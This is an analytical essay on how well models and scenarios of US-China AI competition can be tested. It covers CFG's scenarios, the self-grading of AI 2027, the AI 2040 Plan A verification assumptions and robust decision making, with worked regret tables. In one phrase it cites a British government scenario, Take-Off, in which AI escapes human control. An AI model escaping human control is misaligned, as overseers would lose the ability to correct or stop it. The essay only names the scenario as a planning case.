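E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²]

X stands for all the variables, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the prediction. The term E[Var(Y|X)] is *irreducible error*, the variation in outcomes among people with identical values on every variable. Only new variables can reduce it. The last term is *learning error*, the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for such people, which arises because the modeller has too few cases or the wrong formula.

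Adding a relevant variable reduces irreducible error because it separates cases that previously looked identical. But it also leaves fewer cases of each kind to learn from. With 100 past cases, three yes-or-no variables make eight groups of about 12, which is enough for a rough average. Seven variables make 128 groups, so some must be empty.

Regression avoids this problem by assuming that each variable has the same effect in every group, but it also fails if the list is long enough. A regression with 55 weights and a constant can fit any 56 cases perfectly, as long as no variable merely duplicates others. It could do so even if a coin toss had decided every outcome, and it would then be useless for predicting new cases.

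Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the variables had missed. Many of these families had children who had done much better or worse at school than the best algorithm predicted. One boy, whom they call Charles, attended an online school. During the term whose grades were being predicted, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games, and he reported an average grade of 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His mother then moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. A girl they call Bella began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed.

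Nobody could have measured these events when the children were nine. Other important facts were measurable but missing, such as that an elderly neighbour got one girl ready for school every morning. The interviews did not reveal a small set of extra variables that would have greatly improved the predictions for everyone, because the reasons seemed to differ from family to family.

An AI race is likely to have events of this kind too. A president may change advisers, or a laboratory may discover a better method by chance, after the modeller has recorded all the values. A model of thousands of families can still be right about the group because such surprises partly average out, but they don't average out when there is only one race.

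### Outcomes to test against

All these researchers could find out if they were wrong. Goldstone and colleagues could check their work against 141 crises, and the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge could use data on thousands of children who had already turned 15. Researchers on armed conflict now get results even faster. In a contest reported by PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, 13 teams forecast conflict deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The official count for July was due in August, so the teams would start learning how accurate they were within weeks.

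Regular checks also show which part of a forecast to trust. PRIO's *Can We Predict Civil War?* reports a comparison of civil-war forecasts with what happened between 2010 and 2018. The model was good at separating countries that had civil wars from those that never did, but less good at predicting exactly when a war would start. Users needed this comparison to know that they could rely on the list of countries more than on the dates.

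AI competition offers no comparable record, since the only race so far has not finished, and a few finished races would not be enough. The four-variable model of instability has seven weights, because regime type has five categories, and it was fitted to about 17 crises per weight. At that ratio, a model with 55 weights would need about 920 crises, which would take about 320 years to occur worldwide at the 1955 to 2003 rate.

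The benchmark in the Fragile Families Challenge also included an earlier value of the outcome among its four variables, which a model of an AI war cannot do. A child's grades at nine are an obvious clue to grades at 15.

Modellers can still test parts of a list on events that recur. New figures for the gap between American and Chinese models come out every few months, and governments keep changing their export controls and voting on AI bills. PolicyCast's 153 recent policies are a starting point for such tests. A team could record forecasts of these events from a short list and a long one, then check after a year which forecasts were more accurate. The better list would deserve some trust on bills and export controls, though its weights might not apply to a war.

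## What the models can and cannot tell policymakers

Claims about what cannot happen are easier to test than stories about what might, because a single counterexample refutes them, while almost any outcome is consistent with a story. When the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) cut down its list of variables, it excluded every world in which the US and China escalate their AI rivalry while AI still cannot automate AI research. The project finished in April 2025, so readers can now compare that rule with a year and a half of events.

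### Did CFG's rule hold?

CFG's threshold for automated research is a threefold speed-up of the whole research process, which AI had probably not reached by mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists several estimates. In a METR study, AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this range was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated an average speed-up of four times for their own coding. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for all the labour in AI research.

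Even if coding became four times as fast, the whole process would speed up threefold only if coding took at least 89 per cent of the total time. If coding took half of the time, the process would become only 1.6 times as fast. But the answer could soon change. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles the speed of coding and that this gain doubles every five months, which would make coding three times as fast within five months.

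The definition of an escalating rivalry is harder to apply. Both governments must have launched big projects, such as investments of over $10 billion, nationalisation or a far-reaching partnership with companies. They must also have done so to win a decisive strategic advantage, which CFG describes as AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence.

The spending threshold alone is very easy to meet. The US set aside about $52 billion for its chip industry in 2022, and China created a chip fund of about $47 billion in 2024. If such spending were enough, the rule was already false when CFG wrote it. CFG presumably meant projects aimed at winning an AI race, and there is little sign of those in either country. Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre programme that Donald Trump announced in January 2025, relies on companies' money. The mid-2026 update concludes that China had probably not merged its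 AI projects, because outsiders would have heard about it.

The rule held on the reading that CFG most likely intended, but it has hardly been tested, because neither condition was true in April 2025 and neither seems to have become true since.

CFG justifies the rule by arguing that AI would probably not become a top security priority without huge gains in research speed. That argument looks weaker than the rule itself. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict an American company's newest models, and in November it further restricted China's access to chips. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, both happened without a threefold speed-up. A serious government race before AI research is automated is therefore quite conceivable, but the rule excludes it from all of CFG's scenarios.

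### How the AI 2027 forecasters graded themselves

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach to CFG by telling one story with two endings, attaching dates and numbers to it, and aiming for predictive accuracy. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races its domestic competitors and a Chinese company towards superintelligence.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put actual progress at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Some predictions did much better than others:

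| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its domestic rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58 to 66 per cent. Weighting all 15 numerical predictions equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, because seven concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The forecasters prefer the grouped figure because they don't want computing power to dominate the result. That is reasonable, but grouping is also a choice of weights, and readers could trust the grade more if the forecasters had made that choice before the results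 were in.

By mid-2026, the same group estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. This doesn't necessarily mean that events had moved closer to the scenario, because the group had also removed some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

An outside assessment, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), follows 53 predictions and counts 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind schedule, and the other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. A headline could therefore report a success rate of 51 per cent, counting all 53 predictions, or 87 per cent, counting only the 31 with a clear verdict.

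The 53 predictions also amount to far fewer than 53 independent tests. If AI progress slows down, predictions about coding, revenue and valuations may all be late for the same reason.

In a model of an AI race, the predictions about actors matter most, and their record is mixed. The story put China's best models about six months behind America's, and by one measure the gap in mid-2026 was about four months. But the American companies were much closer together than predicted, which leaves the leader less room to slow down. The story also predicted that China's government would recognize the importance of the race and concentrate its resources by mid-2026, which the forecasters count as a miss. Good predictions about the technology are therefore not a reason to trust the same model's predictions about governments.

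### A recommendation in the form of a scenario

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*. In its main scenario, Plan A, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They make AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

Plan A recommends a plan that the forecasters don't expect governments to carry out, and predicts what would happen if they did. One supplement sets out the assumptions, and others cover the underlying forecasts of AI progress, economic growth, computing power, secret AI projects and the possible decline of the agreement.

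In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, reports its designers' estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. If China hid the rest and used them for a secret project, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The agreement therefore has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

Much depends on inspectors finding 98.5 per cent of the chips. If they found only 97 per cent, twice as many would be missing. Suppose a secret project with 1.5 per cent of the chips would need 12 years and, as a crude approximation, that doubling its chips would halve that time. With 3 per cent, it would need six years and could finish in 2035, five years before the planned arrival of superintelligence.

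In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a stress test cannot assume the political change on which the policy depends. Friedman reports that the plan's designers give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and give the agreement a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6 per cent a year, and the agreement would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040.

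Recommending a plan is meant to make it more likely, so a low chance of it happening is a weak objection. Friedman's argument about bargaining is more serious. The plan gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which might persuade Beijing to accept it but lead Washington to refuse. An American president can choose to follow the American half of Plan A but cannot control how China, Taiwan or the Netherlands will respond. According to Alexander, America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries pursue their own interests. The predictions about those other countries therefore most need outside checking.

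### Why one history cannot confirm a set of scenarios

At most one of CFG's ten endings can come true. If an ending doesn't happen, that won't refute it, because CFG claimed only that it was possible. A close resemblance between one ending and real events wouldn't confirm the set either, because a sufficiently varied set always contains something similar to what happened.

With CFG's nine yes-or-no variables, it is easy for a scenario to resemble what later happens. If one scenario has nine yeses and another has nine noes, every possible history matches one of them on at least five variables. Seven well-chosen scenarios are enough to guarantee a match on at least six. If a think tank published ten scenarios and later announced that one had been right about six of the nine variables, the match might not reflect any forecasting skill.

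The British scenarios are even harder to contradict. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of all five, and says it could move from one to another. This is sensible advice for users, but it means that only a future outside the range of the scales could count against the scenarios, which is how the low end of the 2023 capability scale failed.

History also cannot show what would have happened under a different policy. Suppose the US and China sign an agreement in 2029 and there is no catastrophe by 2040. Supporters would credit the agreement, and sceptics would reply that there had never been much danger. A model can compare outcomes with and without the agreement, but observers would see only the outcome with it.

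### Testing a policy against several futures

Scenarios can still improve a decision without being confirmed. The British office tells departments to consider their policies under each scenario and ask, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" They can then see how a policy might need to change to meet its objectives in each future. The office also suggests using the scenarios for contingency planning and early warnings. Because the scenarios are deliberately broad, it encourages each policy team to write more specific versions for its own sector.

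Suppose the government of State A is choosing a policy towards State B. It could impose strict export controls on chips. It could lift all controls in exchange for an agreement with inspections. Or it could keep some controls and offer State B limited inspections on both sides. The government considers three futures and scores each policy from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better outcomes:

| | Chips decide the race | Open-weight models close the gap | State B hides chips | Largest regret |
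|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 90 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Full agreement | 50 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Some controls, limited inspections | 70 | 60 | 50 | 20 |

*Regret* is the difference between a policy's score and the best score available in the same future. If open-weight models close the gap, strict controls score 30 while a full agreement would have scored 80, so their regret is 50.

If a government trusted a forecast that chips would decide the race, it would choose strict controls. The mixed policy stays within 20 points of the best choice in all three futures, though it is never the best itself. That makes it the most *robust* of the three policies, meaning that it does acceptably well in every future considered. If the forecast about chips turns out to be right, however, the mixed policy will score 20 points lower than strict controls.

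A compromise isn't always robust, though. If State B refused any inspections while some controls remained, the mixed policy might score only 60, 30 and 30. Its largest regret would then be 50, no better than that of strict controls. The scores are judgements too, so the government should vary them and check whether it would still choose the same policy.

### Searching for the conditions of failure

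Three futures chosen by hand can easily miss the one in which a policy fails. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed a more systematic approach, now called *robust decision making*. Analysts usually predict the future first and then look for the best policy. Lempert, Popper and Bankes start with a policy and search for the futures in which it fails:

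1. The analysts choose a policy and define failure.
2. They run a model thousands of times with different combinations of uncertain inputs.
3. They look for a simple description of the runs in which the policy fails.
4. They change the policy to deal with those conditions and run the model again.
5. Policymakers compare the remaining weaknesses and decide which they can accept.

In Gan's simple model of a pause in AI development, for example, a secret project needs 12 months to catch up if it starts with the pause, 8.6 months if it starts a year in, and 5.7 months if it starts two years in. The agreement fails if inspectors take longer than that to find the project. Suppose the model is run equally often for each starting date, with inspection times spread evenly between 3 and 15 months.

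The agreement then fails in 52 per cent of the runs. The next step is to find out what the failures have in common. In 84 per cent of the failures, inspectors take more than 8.6 months, and when they are that slow, the agreement fails 82 per cent of the time. Negotiators could therefore pay for faster inspections, or they could freeze the number of chips as well as the research. If a freeze kept the catch-up time at 12 months throughout the pause, the agreement would fail in only 25 per cent of the runs.

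These percentages are shares of the runs, not probabilities, because the modeller decided how many runs to give each combination. If inspectors almost always needed less than five months, the agreement would be very safe, even though it fails in half of the runs.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes demonstrated their approach on the conflict between economic growth and the environment. Policies that adapted to new information did better across many futures than policies fixed in advance. An AI agreement could adapt in the same way, for instance by requiring more frequent inspections as the number of chips grows.

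The approach only works with a model that a computer can run, and neither CFG nor the British office has built one. It also cannot find a failure caused by something the modeller left out. The pause example leaves out the possibility that a president withdraws from the agreement, so no run will show it.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Neither scenario project gave likelihoods, for different reasons. The Government Office for Science distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve deep uncertainty. CFG left them out because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions that lead to it.

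The case for assigning probabilities is that policymakers cannot avoid using them. How much a department should spend on preparing for Take-Off, the British scenario in which AI outperforms experts and escapes human control, depends on how likely that scenario is. Without official numbers, some civil servants will treat all five scenarios as equally likely and others will ignore Take-Off. The office's own key findings use words such as "likely" and "expected", which express probabilities without giving numbers. Its claim that data cannot resolve uncertainty is too strong, since three years of data ruled out the low end of its first capability scale.

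There are good reasons not to assign probabilities to scenarios. Probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent across futures that exclude one another, and the British scenarios deliberately overlap. A detailed story is also very unlikely to come true exactly. If it has 20 independent details, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the whole story has a 12 per cent chance, although the details may make it more convincing to a reader.

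Experts' probability estimates can also change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A government document that cited the earlier date might have been outdated by the time it was approved.

The best solution is probably to attach probabilities to events instead of stories. For example, experts can estimate the probability that the best open-weight model will be less than six months behind the best closed one in December 2027, and later check whether it was. The stories can still be used as test cases, without probabilities.

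Analysts can also work out how precise a probability needs to be. In State A's decision, suppose the future in which chips decide the race is as likely as the one in which State B hides chips. Strict controls then have the highest average score if the chance that open-weight models close the gap is below 33 per cent. The mixed policy is best between 33 and 56 per cent, and a full agreement is best above that. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 10 or 25 per cent can therefore still agree on the policy. A government that cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average could still prefer the mixed policy at 25 per cent, knowing that strict controls score higher on average.

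### How scenarios mislead

People often read a scenario as a forecast with a fixed date. The title of *AI 2027* encouraged this, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to prevent misunderstandings. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive. Their median estimates were somewhat later, which means they thought it more likely than not to arrive after 2027. A policymaker who planned only for 2027 would have misread the scenario, as would one who dismissed all of it when the first predictions came late.

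False precision is another problem. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) describes how modellers predicted 510,000 COVID-19 deaths in the United Kingdom if nobody took any action. Varying just one parameter gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000, and varying the others could have widened it further. Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily make it more precise. An American safety model for a nuclear waste site had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, but one key variable, the time water needs to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

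Scenario projects can create the same impression with graphs. CFG drew curves of computing power for each of its scenarios. Growth starts at 2.5 times a year in the scenario where progress stalls and at 3.5 times a year in the fastest one. CFG chose these rates to match the stories, so the curves cannot be evidence that the stories are realistic. CFG does advise readers to compare the curves with one another and not rely on any single figure.

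The most serious misuse of these models is choosing assumptions to make a favoured policy look good. Saltelli and colleagues describe a model of shoreline erosion that the US Army Corps of Engineers used to justify beach projects. The model could not realistically predict how waves erode a beach or whether adding sand would help, and users could easily manipulate it to make projects look worthwhile. Advocates could manipulate AI scenario models in much the same way, for example by leaving out open-weight models so that chip controls look more effective, or by assuming that inspectors find every chip so that a treaty does.

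The AI Futures Project offers a partial remedy called *scenario scrutiny*. Anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a detailed and plausible story in which it succeeds. If they can't, the policy probably has a problem. Writing such a story shows only that success is possible, and people who like a policy are good at imagining how it might succeed. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) calls for a large set of competing scenarios, including some for rival plans. It would help even more if each plan's opponents wrote a scenario in which the plan fails. Friedman's critique of *Plan A* contains the beginnings of one, in which each side deliberately leaves its data centres vulnerable to attack and a false alarm tempts one of them to strike first.

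### What modellers should publish

Saltelli and colleagues ask modellers to be open about their assumptions, the limits of complexity, their purposes and values, the consequences of publishing numbers, and what they don't know. For a model of AI competition, that would mean publishing at least the following:

- **The source of every input.** The labels that Dave and colleagues gave their assumptions are a good example.
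- **The range of results when everything uncertain varies together.** This includes the equations and the boundaries of the model, such as which countries count as actors. When three of the manifesto's signatories did this for forecasts of irrigated farmland, the estimates varied more than fivefold.
- **A simple version in plain language.** Outsiders should be able to change an assumption and see what happens, as they can with RAND's formula for when a country gains by accelerating.
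- **The purpose and the values.** These include how much worse the model treats one catastrophe than another.
- **Results with no more digits than the range supports.** If the chance of a crisis could be anything from 10 to 40 per cent, "25.6 per cent" is misleading.
- **The questions the model cannot answer.** Saltelli and colleagues praise the epidemiologist Anthony Fauci for telling a politician that "there is no number-answer to your question".

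Experience with *AI 2027* suggests adding dated predictions to this list, along with a grading method that the modeller fixes in advance. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an influential 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, also states what evidence would reverse each verdict. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and one, that open-weight models would fade, as clearly wrong. A model built on that prediction would have badly underestimated how quickly rivals can catch up.

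Publishing all this would make models easier to criticise, which may be why few projects do it. It would also make it harder for politicians to attribute their decisions to a model. In State A's case, the table shows that the mixed policy scores 20 points lower than strict controls if the race depends on chips, 10 points lower if State B hides chips, and 30 points higher if open-weight models close the gap. Whether the mixed policy is worth choosing depends on how much risk the country is willing to take, and the government is responsible for that decision.
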